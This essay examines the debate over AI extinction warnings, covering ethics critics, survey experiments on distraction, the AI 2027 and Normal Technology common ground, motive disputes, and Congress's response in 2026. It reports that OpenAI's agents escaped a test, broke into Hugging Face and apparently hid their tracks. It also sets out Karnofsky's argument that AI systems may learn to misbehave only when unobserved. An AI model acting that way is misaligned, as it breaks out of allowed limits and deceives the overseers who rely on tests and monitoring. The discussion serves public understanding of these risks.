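AI ethics scholars often object to the extinction statement for a different reason. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harms AI already does. In PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* (2023), her colleague Dylan Baker lists harms such as exploited workers, stolen data and the climate effects of AI's resource use. In its response to the pause letter, DAIR said that harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

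The dispute is partly about blame, as well as the order of priorities. A warning that AI may escape human control draws attention to the machine, but DAIR wants attention on the company that built it, the workers who labelled its data and the people its errors affect.

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the ambition to build AGI to a group of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, which they said had roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They also argued, independently of this history, that engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything the way they can test one built for a defined task. They therefore urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI.

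This conclusion is surprisingly close to a prohibition on superintelligence. Someone who fears extinction and someone who thinks "safe AGI" is a meaningless promise could both oppose building it. They would have trouble agreeing on a joint statement of their reasons, however, because Gebru and Torres see many of the people who warn about extinction as part of the problem.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field of AI safety shouldn't be sharply divided into catastrophic and other harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues more specifically that the social and political harms of existing AI systems could worsen other threats to humanity. If AI weakened people's ability to agree on facts, for example, governments might respond worse to a pandemic. A message based on this idea could honestly mention both kinds of harm, but it wouldn't settle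 which should get priority when a committee's time is limited.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The two sides could accept having different priorities if attention to one harm didn't reduce attention to the other, but many critics think it does. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called for "serious discussion about actual risks", wording that implies extinction isn't one of them.

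Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim on the public in experiments with news headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. If warnings about extinction distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than people who saw no headlines.

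| Rating of immediate harms after reading about extinction | Change | p-value after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, February (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same, June (1–5 scale) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| How likely they are, May (1–10 scale) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same, June (1–10 scale) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How large their impact would be, May (1–10 scale) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
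| The same, June (1–10 scale) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.)

Five of the six changes go in the opposite direction from what critics feared. The exception, a drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, narrowly missed significance and didn't reappear in June's larger sample. A rough calculation from the uncorrected p-value suggests the June result is compatible with anything from a drop of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely.

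This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses, but it doesn't extend to institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions still open. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

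Governments' actions in 2023 provide mixed evidence on whether warnings about extreme AI risks draw attention away from other harms. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI came five months after the extinction statement and dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as extreme risks. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risks concerned the more extreme ones. The same person can at least advocate for action on both. Alex Sobel, who wants Britain to ban superintelligence, also chaired the committee that proposed an AI law to protect human rights.

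*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Critics say such talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate and turns lawmakers towards future systems. Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings about extinction do, and that extra money could support work on both present and future harms. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Their objections show that critics haven't proved the distraction argument, but not that it's false.

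The argument also depends on the earlier dispute about how likely extinction is, which more experiments on attention won't settle. A little distraction from other problems may be acceptable to someone who thinks the chance is 10%, but someone who thinks it is zero will consider every hour spent on extinction wasted, even if nobody would have spent that hour on bias.

### What opponents could agree to do

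The most useful attempt so far to bridge a disagreement came from two groups that had published rival forecasts in April 2025. In "AI 2027", Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others described AI systems that automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

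Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines did with most physical ones. But they think AI can only learn to do much of this work through contact with the real world, and that firms adopt technology slowly. Speeding up research in a data centre wouldn't remove either limit. They expect that humans will still outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years, and that controlling AI systems will be an important part of human work.

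In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a "middle ground" with "AI 2027" is hard to find. The two groups found common ground without adopting a middle position. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a text from conversations with both sides, and they rewrote it until everyone was satisfied. The magazine Asterisk published the result, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November.

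It lists 11 points of agreement. About half are forecasts or conditional claims:

- AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper.
- Strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within ten years.
- AI will probably soon match experts on most existing tests.
- It may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight in 2029, and strong AGI probably won't exist by then.
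- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

The other points concern safety and policy:

- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AIs should not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, with regular independent audits and better protection for whistleblowers.
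- Governments need their own technical expertise.
- Wider use of AI in the economy is generally good.
- A secret, rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks. Both sides could accept that AI able to do virtually everything people do would obviously not be a normal technology, and still disagree about whether such AI is coming. Their agreement also covers mainly the next few years. The two forecasts would separate when strong AGI was due, and at the time the three "AI 2027" authors gave median dates for that of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The list includes neither a pause nor a prohibition.

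Yet it is much more useful to a legislator than the extinction statement. The joint text shows that people who expect superintelligence and people who don't both want independent audits, so a legislator can support audits without first deciding who is right. Kapoor and colleagues also state the remaining disagreement beside many of the points, which a short statement with hundreds of signatories has no room to do. On alignment, for instance, Narayanan and Kapoor expect other means of control to help, while the "AI 2027" team expects those means to fail against superhuman systems.

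The text also has clear disadvantages. It runs to more than 2,000 words, and almost nobody outside the field has heard of its authors, whereas a busy minister would remember Hinton's name and the word "extinction". Writing it took half a dozen people months of conversation, and a thousand people couldn't work that way. Agreement on a measure also doesn't make it effective. Romanosky and colleagues surveyed experts, who rated mandatory audits among the least promising options.

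Opponents can also make their disagreement easier to resolve by saying what would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in Asterisk that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement. The two groups were working on measurements that could show which future is approaching. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, instead look for agreement on what a good outcome needs. They propose that people must keep meaningful agency and that rival powers need enough stability to build a world where that is possible. Almost anyone could accept those goals, but a legislator who did would still not know which bill to support.

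### Whose motives can be trusted

Critics have also asked what the people who give the warning stand to gain. When the extinction statement appeared in 2023, Baker called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!" before a fight, though he told PopSci that most of them meant well. Swoboda and colleagues write that Gebru doubted the credibility of people who praised AI's potential and then began to warn of its dangers.

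Critics of the AI companies' warnings disagree about what the companies gain from them. If the warnings are hype, they should make AI look powerful and attract customers. But LeCun thinks they frighten the public and are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he worries that large companies will shape regulation to protect themselves from new competitors. LeCun has an interest in this too, since his company, AMI Labs, is a new competitor.

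By 2026 the main target had changed from companies to a movement, effective altruism. It began around 2009, when Oxford philosophers tried to find out which charities do the most good per dollar. Many of its followers came to see AI as a threat to humanity and took jobs at the leading AI companies. In September, several Trump administration officials attacked the movement by name. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to laws.

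The officials were reacting partly to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. A week later the AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but described the resignation as part of an organised media campaign (Goertzel 2026, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*). In late October The Stanford Review, a student publication, made the same charge about almost everything that had happened since July, alleging a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

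| What the Stanford Review reports | What it infers or implies | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two non-profits that helped organise *Pacing the Frontier* have staff or funders with ties to effective altruism | The movement used the letter to gain influence | People who have long feared AI work for and fund groups that share the fear |
| Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Ted Lieu's campaign and first among Jay Obernolte's; both introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach | The money helped produce the bills | Lieu had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and a breach is an obvious occasion for a bill |
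| The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his post, and known campaigners shared the post within 15 minutes | A planned media campaign | This one is largely right, but planning an announcement doesn't make it insincere |

Coxon's account partly supports the critics. He says he decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Those people quickly amplified his warning, and some of their organisations have funders connected to effective altruism. So there was coordination, at least over publicity. The evidence doesn't show that anyone told him what to believe, or that the movement caused the breach behind much of the alarm. The *Review* itself calls the breach a "standalone cybersecurity incident". It also describes *Pacing the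 Frontier* as a call to slow down, although the signatories had asked only for the tools to do so. It prints no response from the people it names.

People can also use an argument from association against almost anyone. An essay by Ian Duncan, which Huxiu published in Chinese, says that Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the *Stanford Review*, has placed AI safety advocates in the "legions of the Antichrist". It also says he spent years funding the community many of them came from. Readers can't judge from either connection whether the *Review* got its facts right.

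A speaker's motive does matter when the listener has only the speaker's word to rely on. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. An independent expert would warn of the danger with 80% probability if it were real and 10% if it weren't, so hearing the expert's warning should raise the legislator's estimate to about 47%. Now suppose the warning comes from a company chief who profits from alarm and would give it with 90% probability either way. The legislator learns nothing from this warning and should stay at 10%, not go lower, because a biased warning is not evidence of safety.

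Shared motives also make a long list of signatories weaker evidence. If fifty signatories learned their arguments from one another, a legislator shouldn't treat them as fifty independent witnesses. This is a fair criticism of appeals to consensus, and the ties that the *Stanford Review* lists give it some support. It applies much less to evidence that outsiders can check, such as a record of what OpenAI's agents did.

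A company's motives are more relevant to judging the rules it proposes than to judging its claim that AI is dangerous. The company can be right about the danger and still propose rules that only a large company can afford to follow. A legislator can check for this by asking who would pay for a rule and who would escape it.

No wording can make people trust each other, but some requests are easier to support without trust. Duncan thinks Coxon may well be sincere, but objects that the people who evaluate AI systems and the people who build them belong to the same small circle. He wants compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication of results and outside supervision. These demands overlap with the audits and disclosure that Kapoor and colleagues agreed on. Critics who suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger and campaigners who suspect them of hiding it have equal reason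 to want such checks.

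## What a simple message leaves out or distorts

A legislator who can check a warning without trusting the speaker still has to work out what a short text leaves out. Most omissions are harmless, but a simplification is misleading if the listener would choose differently after hearing what was left out.

Whether a simple message is a fair summary or a misleading one depends on the decision it informs. A minister deciding whether to meet a group of researchers needs to know little more than that they fear extinction. The same message can mislead a minister who is choosing between a ban on superintelligence and a faster national programme to build it, because that choice requires knowing why the researchers fear extinction.

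### One number for a divided profession

*As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, a September 2026 *New York Times* article by Sanger and Volz, opens with warnings of "maybe a 10 percent chance of the end of civilization". The reporters later cite Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10%. They add that many computer scientists think such warnings are inflated, and that nobody can know whether Hubinger's estimate is right. People who remember only the number will lose this context.

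The average estimate is 10% whether every expert says 10% or half say 1% and half say 19%. A legislator who trusts all of them equally and has to decide today can use 10% in both cases, but the difference matters if there is time to find out more.

Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of damage, and a law that would certainly prevent it costs 4 (all these figures are invented). If the risk is 10%, the law prevents an expected 10 units of damage, for a net gain of 6. Now suppose the experts are split evenly between 19%, where the law gains 15, and 1%, where it loses 3. A legislator who thinks each group is equally likely to be right and acts at once can still expect to gain 6, the average of the two. But if research could first show which group is right, the legislator would pass the law only in the 19% case, and the expected gain would rise to 7.5. Settling the dispute is therefore worth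 up to 1.5 units, minus any harm done while waiting. If all the experts say 10% for the same reasons, there is no such dispute to settle. So a legislator who hears only the average can't see one of the main arguments for funding research.

A single number can also cover several dangers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, believes Amodei puts the chance of catastrophic misalignment below 5%. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks Amodei sees a fairly high risk of permanent dictatorship or something like it. Either could be wrong about Amodei's views. But if they are right, a legislator who took 25% as Amodei's estimate of the chance of losing control of AI would overstate his estimate at least fivefold, and might fund alignment work when Amodei was mostly worried about who would control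 the AI.

A single number is much clearer than "a serious risk", which one listener may take to mean 1% and another 50%. But an open letter could show how much its signatories' estimates differ in only a few more words, such as "Half of us say 1% and half say 19%", if the organisers were willing to ask for those estimates.

### Extinction without a cause

A listener who is told that AI could kill everyone, but not how, can't check the reasoning and can only decide whether to believe the speaker. Sanger and Volz report that when a journalist asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said he had none and turned to the danger of not winning at AI. The question included no cause of extinction, so he could dismiss it in a sentence. A question about why OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face might not have changed his mind, but it would at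 least have required him to discuss a real event.

The right remedy also depends on the cause. Someone who imagines a terrorist using AI to design a virus might want the government to restrict the best models to a few trusted companies. That would do little to stop a trusted company from losing control of its own model, and it could make it more likely that a few companies or officials gain too much power.

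People also need to know the cause to interpret later evidence. Holden Karnofsky (2023) makes this point in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He used to run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and has since joined Anthropic. He worries that after AI systems cause some alarming incidents, developers will train them to stop misbehaving, and people will see fewer incidents and conclude that the problem is solved. In this scenario, the training has actually taught the systems to misbehave only when nobody will notice or when people can no longer stop them.

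He compares this to professional cycling's anti-doping efforts, during which Lance Armstrong appeared unusually clean because he was unusually good at hiding his drug use. He adds a second difficulty, named after King Lear, who had to judge his daughters before he gave them his kingdom. An AI system that behaves well while people are in charge may stop once it has the power to ignore them.

A politician who knows only that "AI is dangerous" would take a fall in incidents as good news, while one who understood why it is dangerous would ask whether the tests can distinguish good behaviour from concealment. That question has become less theoretical since 2023, when Karnofsky thought that existing systems didn't really deceive people in this way. Three years later, Sanger and Volz wrote that the agents that broke into Hugging Face appeared to have conspired to hide their tracks.

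Karnofsky therefore wants people to understand the danger well enough to hold a reasonable position in a detailed argument. That is a lot to ask of a legislator with two policy staff, and organisers of short statements can answer that the text was only meant to start the conversation. García Martínez, for example, showed parliamentarians the list of signatories before explaining the mechanism. This works for people who get a 45-minute briefing, but doesn't help the much larger number who see only a headline.

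A longer text does not necessarily explain the cause either. Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book complained that it relied on parables and vague theory instead of testable claims. Adding one clause to a short statement, such as "because AI systems may learn goals that their developers did not intend", might do more good. Organisers would lose some signatures because the claim is disputed, but readers would learn much more from the people who still signed.

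### Comparisons with nuclear war and pandemics

The Center for AI Safety's statement puts AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. As a claim about priorities, the comparison holds as long as the stakes are similar. But listeners know something about how governments handle those dangers, and may assume that the same methods will work for AI. Sanger and Volz, for instance, contrast Washington's light approach to AI with the Atomic Energy Commission and Cold War arms control treaties.

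| Assumption | Nuclear weapons | Pandemics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can detect the danger | Mostly, because uranium plants and test explosions are hard to hide | Usually, though often only after people fall ill | Partly, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips, but anyone who has a finished model can copy it |
| Treaties can limit it | Sometimes, helped by the fact that bombs have almost no commercial use | Sometimes, because every country wants outbreaks to stop | With more difficulty, because the same systems are worth a great deal of money |
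| Fear of retaliation prevents it | Often, between states | No, for a natural outbreak | It may stop a state from attacking with AI, but not an accident that nobody intended |

Detection is the assumption that carries over best. Karnofsky writes on Cold Takes that the United States already looks for signs of other countries' nuclear weapons programmes without their permission, and can respond with measures ranging from threats of sanctions to cyberattacks and military strikes. He suggests that governments could similarly watch for projects that use huge amounts of computing power and won't show whether they meet safety standards. Such projects would be harder to detect if chips got cheaper or developers learned to train dangerous systems with fewer chips.

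People who want a ban disagree about how far the history of treaties shows that one is feasible. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that governments have often banned things far less dangerous than superintelligence. Alexander replied that he doubted anyone had ever competently banned something so valuable and so far along. Bensinger accepted that the history doesn't show a ban would be easy, and said he had meant only that people are too quick to call it impossible.

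Deterrence is the idea that applies least well to AI. It depends on a leader holding back from an action they want to take for fear of retaliation. A company that loses control of a superintelligence has not decided to cause a catastrophe, so a threat to punish the catastrophe comes too late to affect its choice. Governments could instead threaten to retaliate against anyone who builds such a system, but they would need to detect the work and agree on which systems are prohibited.

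Sanger and Volz also recall Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine". After the attacks of September 2001, he feared that Pakistani scientists could help al-Qaeda develop a nuclear weapon, and held that the government had to act even if the risk was remote. This rule only works when acting is not comparably dangerous. Applied to AI, it leads to a contradiction, because the government would have to halt development if there were a 1% chance of extinction, and speed it up if there were a 1% chance that a hostile state would build superintelligence first.

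The comparison with nuclear war is probably still the fastest way to convey how much is at stake, and none of this makes it dishonest. Speakers can qualify it by adding that accidents with AI can't be deterred the way a nuclear attack can, which matters to a legislator about to copy a nuclear treaty.

### Dates that pass

Giving a date makes a warning urgent and lets people check it. But if the date passes without a disaster, they may conclude that there was never any danger, when only the timing was wrong.

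In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Nearly a decade later, hospitals were still short of radiologists, and sceptics now bring up the forecast when he warns about much larger dangers. Environmentalists have had the same problem with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines did kill many people in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted.

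Many warnings that give a date for an AI catastrophe are really probabilities, and people drop the probability when they repeat them. Christiano gave a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control over three years, so he thought it much more likely that none would happen. Suppose a legislator gives a 50% chance each to his estimate and a sceptic's estimate of zero being right. After three years without a catastrophe, the legislator should lower the chance that Christiano was right only to about 46% (0.425 ÷ 0.925). If he had said the catastrophe was certain, that chance should fall to zero. A journalist who shortens "15% over three years" to "within three years" therefore makes his forecast look wrong if three years pass without a catastrophe.

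After a false alarm, weather forecasters can regain trust by correctly predicting the next storm, but people who warn about extinction can't regain trust by being right, because the public wouldn't survive to see it.

Refusing to give any date also has drawbacks. Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University told Sanger and Volz that there are only two ways to respond to exponential growth, too early or too late. A researcher who waits until nobody could accuse them of a false alarm may well be too late. Researchers could avoid some of the problem by tying the warning to an observable event, such as AI systems doing most of the research on their successors, and by saying in advance what would make them less worried.

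### Why leaders may want it first

Karnofsky describes how an attempt to persuade a friend can go wrong. You want the friend to accept that AI could soon be very powerful, and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. You start with the first claim because the friend won't care about the danger unless they believe AI could be that powerful. But the first claim is also easier to understand, so your friend accepts it, misses the second, and tries to help the right country build powerful AI as fast as possible.

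On Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls this the "competition" frame, in which the main question is who builds powerful AI first. In the "caution" frame, the main question is whether everyone might lose. People who think in terms of competition often want faster development and a harder line towards rival countries, while those who think in terms of caution often want to slow down and build trust with them. Karnofsky sees some truth in both frames, but expects people, especially national security officials, to overrate competition. He says he has seen his story happen in several significant cases but shouldn't describe them, so readers can't check this claim.

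Alexander says Bensinger's own institute provided one such case. He says its staff introduced DeepMind's founders to their funders and helped get Altman and Musk interested in AI. They did warn that AI might destroy the world, but he thinks investors were never going to pay as much attention to that as to the part about enormous power. Bensinger calls this a myth that people repeat because it's funny. He says the institute has spent over 20 years trying hard not to speed up AI, and that any effect it had was small. Shlegeris, who agrees with Alexander on several other points, thinks this accusation is unfair.

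*Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939), which the physicist Leo Szilard mostly drafted, is a better documented but slightly different case. Einstein said that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium now seemed almost certain to be possible, and that it was "conceivable – though much less certain" that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs. One of them, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He recommended that Roosevelt appoint someone to secure a supply of uranium ore and find money to speed up the experiments. He ended by noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating some of the American work.

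Unlike Karnofsky's friend, who does the opposite of what you wanted, the government didn't misunderstand Einstein when it started a programme, because he hadn't asked for restraint. His letter shows how a president may respond to news of a powerful and dangerous technology when it comes with news of a rival. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter*, a US Department of Energy history, describes how the economist Alexander Sachs presented the case to Roosevelt on 11 October 1939. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, but he was convinced by breakfast the next day. He approved research because he believed the country couldn't risk letting Hitler be the only one with such bombs.

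The letter's effect is easy to exaggerate. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) argues that the United States might well have built the bomb at about the same time without it. Roosevelt had already heard about nuclear fission. The committee he set up mostly produced reports, and by early 1941 it had not convinced the officials in charge of wartime science that a bomb was worth trying to build. The decisive push came from Britain, where the MAUD Committee had concluded that a bomb would be much easier to make than the Americans thought. The physicist Mark Oliphant brought this conclusion to Washington, and in late 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research, took over the work and accelerated it. The Nuclear Museum disagrees, saying there is "no doubt" that the letter was vital, because Roosevelt acted on it quickly.

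Both could be right if the letter was vital to the committee but the committee mattered little to the bomb. Wellerstein's account is more useful to people who write open letters. A short message from the world's most famous scientist led to a committee. The bomb programme resulted from technical findings about how hard a bomb would be to build, brought over by someone who made sure the right people understood them. The war had also become far more threatening by then, so the greater detail may not fully explain the difference.

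The fear of a German bomb, which started the Manhattan Project, turned out to be mistaken. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the German programme never got beyond the laboratory and had failed by mid-1942, but the United States didn't learn this until late in the war. By then the American programme no longer depended on the German threat to keep going. Szilard, who had feared a German bomb in 1939, was worried by 1945 that the United States would use its own, and he drafted a petition for the project's scientists. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he would have done nothing.

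Sanger and Volz think the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 were deliberately echoing Einstein's letter. If so, they chose a strange model, since Einstein wanted the government to speed up and they wanted it to develop the means to slow down. Sanger and Volz also write that the signatories called for the industry to slow down, although the text asks only for the tools to do so. A reader who favours research into such tools but opposes a slowdown would have been misled about whether to support the signatories.

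Karnofsky's remedy for the competition problem is to explain how AI could harm the people who build it, and Wasil reached the same conclusion after his meetings in Washington. This seems right, but it is the hardest part of the message to shorten, because the listener has to understand why a system might turn against its own developers. Karnofsky worries that without that explanation, the warning sounds like lazy talk of machines with human feelings.

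Campaigners would now achieve little by staying silent about AI's power. It may have been possible to keep a government from thinking about powerful AI in 2010, but by 2026 heads of government were talking about winning the AI race without prompting. They mostly lack information about the danger to the winner.

### A treaty that became a call for violence

Readers can drop important qualifications even when the writer includes them. In March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that a six-month pause was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with an international agreement, limits on computing power and government tracking of chip sales. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips anyway, he wrote, others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

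Some people repeated Yudkowsky's proposal as a call for violence, or for one country to bomb data centres whenever it liked. That summary is misleading because it omits the treaty and blurs the difference between governments enforcing an agreement and individuals attacking companies. Someone who would support government enforcement but condemn attacks by individuals would judge the proposal quite differently after hearing the full version.

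Some of Yudkowsky's defenders also simplify too much when they say he was only proposing an ordinary treaty. Countries rarely go to war over breaches of arms control agreements, and he wanted to use force even against a country that had never signed. He also wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. A minister who likes the idea of a treaty might well reject one with those terms. His defenders can reply that governments have openly considered airstrikes on nuclear facilities for decades, and that a serious chance of extinction justifies at least as much. That argument supports the proposal, but it doesn't justify leaving the airstrikes out when describing it.

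Yudkowsky could have avoided much of the trouble by writing "enforced by the signatories, if necessary by force", which means nearly the same thing but has no vivid image for people to quote on its own. People who share most of his worries have argued at length about whether he should have done so.

### Plain speech against strategic speech

In 2026 Bensinger wrote on X that effective altruists had harmed the discussion of AI risk by being "extremely strategic and game-playing" about what they say. He accused Amodei and some people around Open Philanthropy of playing down their worries to look credible and save their influence for later. He thinks society depends on experts who say what they believe. When specialists visibly shade the truth for complicated reasons, outsiders can't tell how worried they really are. He also thinks they are bad at this kind of strategy, because they have repeatedly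 underestimated what the public was ready to hear. One example is the prediction that no British politician would sign a text containing the word "extinction".

Alexander replied that the accusation was untrue. Karnofsky had given a 50% chance of doom on his blog and had called the situation terrifying. Amodei had given his figure of 25% and said he wished the world had five to ten more years before human-level AI. Alexander argued that these people didn't believe everything except a pause was hopeless, so they didn't say it. He also defended paying some attention to tone, because he often meets people who were put off by one account of the risk and took it seriously only after reading a gentler one.

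Bensinger answered that finding a few frightening quotations proves little. He wanted to know what an ordinary listener would learn from a company's statements on average, giving more weight to the ones it makes more visible. Amodei gave his 25% when an interviewer asked him for a number on stage, and Anthropic didn't put it on its front page. Bensinger also quoted Amodei telling lawmakers that long-term risks were abstract and distant, and that it might be better to approach them through more immediate risks, even though Amodei expected very powerful AI within years.

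Alexander withdrew his charge that the institute had a strategy of undermining effective altruists, and Bensinger apologised for how he had lumped Amodei together with people at Open Philanthropy. Bensinger had written his post as a quick reply in another discussion, then published it separately without the context. He had also summarised his opponents' views in words chosen to expose their flaws. Although he was arguing for plain speech, his short post misled people about what others believed, and several readers couldn't tell whom he meant.

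A writer can choose words for their effect without misleading anyone. Karnofsky says in a footnote on Cold Takes that he called his essay series "The Most Important Century" partly because he expected such a long time frame to be less exciting to the people he didn't want to encourage. He also accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them. Learning about these choices would give a reader no reason to change their mind about AI.

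Amodei's words to lawmakers, at least as Bensinger quotes them, are harder to defend. A senator who hears that a risk is distant may sensibly leave it to a later Congress, but might act at once on learning that the speaker meant a few years. Sanger and Volz report that Amodei called for a global slowdown in September 2026, so this complaint applies much less to his later public statements.

Experts who adjust their warnings to what an audience will accept can also make plain speakers harder to believe. If legislators come to expect this, they have to guess how far each expert has adjusted, and in which direction. ControlAI's rule of giving every party the same message limits this problem, because listeners can compare what they were told.

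### Trying the test on real listeners

The people who write a message can't easily judge whether its omissions matter, because they already know what they left out. They could test the message before publication by giving it to legislative aides and asking them to choose among policies such as doing nothing, funding safety tests, banning superintelligence or building it faster. They would then supply the missing information, such as the spread of probabilities, the proposed cause and the limits of the nuclear comparison, and ask again. If many aides changed their choice, the message would be misleading for that decision.

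A control group would read something irrelevant between the two questions. With 400 people in each group, the organisers would usually detect a difference of ten percentage points in the share who switched. They should count individual switches as well as totals. If fifty people switched from a ban to a race and fifty switched the other way, the totals would not change, even though the short text had misled a hundred people.

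Someone who disagrees with the message should write the additional information, because an organiser could pick facts that are unlikely to change anyone's mind. The critic's version needs checking too, since true but one-sided details can also mislead. For the extinction statement, it might be fair to have LeCun and Christiano each write a paragraph and to show the aides both.

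## When company insiders gave the warning in 2026

A trial with legislative aides would show how people respond to a warning when little depends on their answer. In September 2026, eight weeks before an election, members of Congress heard the warning from people who worked on the systems and had to respond in public. Nobody planned those months as an experiment, and several possible causes occurred close together, but the dates still rule out some explanations of why politicians responded as they did.

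### From the breach to the accord

- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face.
- 8 September: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that he gave up his equity and that several Anthropic employees publicly echoed him.
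- 9 September: Senator Bernie Sanders invited other lawmakers to a private briefing on AI risks the following week, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.
- 12 September: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.
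- 23 September: Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported.
- 25 September: after Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the US government announced a dialogue between the two countries on "super intelligence" and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported.
- 29 September: Trump signed the voluntary White House accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes its main content as internal and external audits of safety.

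### How far politicians moved

Coxon and his colleagues got Congress's attention within days. Members and aides told Sanger and Volz that, until that week, many lawmakers had thought about AI mainly because voters disliked data centres. According to Solender, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action by 11 September. The table shows where six decision-makers stand on the five results of persuasion.

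| Decision-maker | Response | Furthest result on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Paulina Luna, Republican representative | Proposed a special session of Congress on AI | Public stance |
| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | Said "This is scary stuff" and hoped for progress on a Democrat's bill | Public stance |
| Adam Schiff, Democratic senator | Called for legislation on 13 September; later introduced the MONITOR Act | Public stance |
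| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | Had his subcommittee investigate the breach | Action, but aimed at a single company |
| Mike Johnson, Republican Speaker of the House | Opposed emergency legislation; suggested that Congress meet the company chiefs | Hearing |
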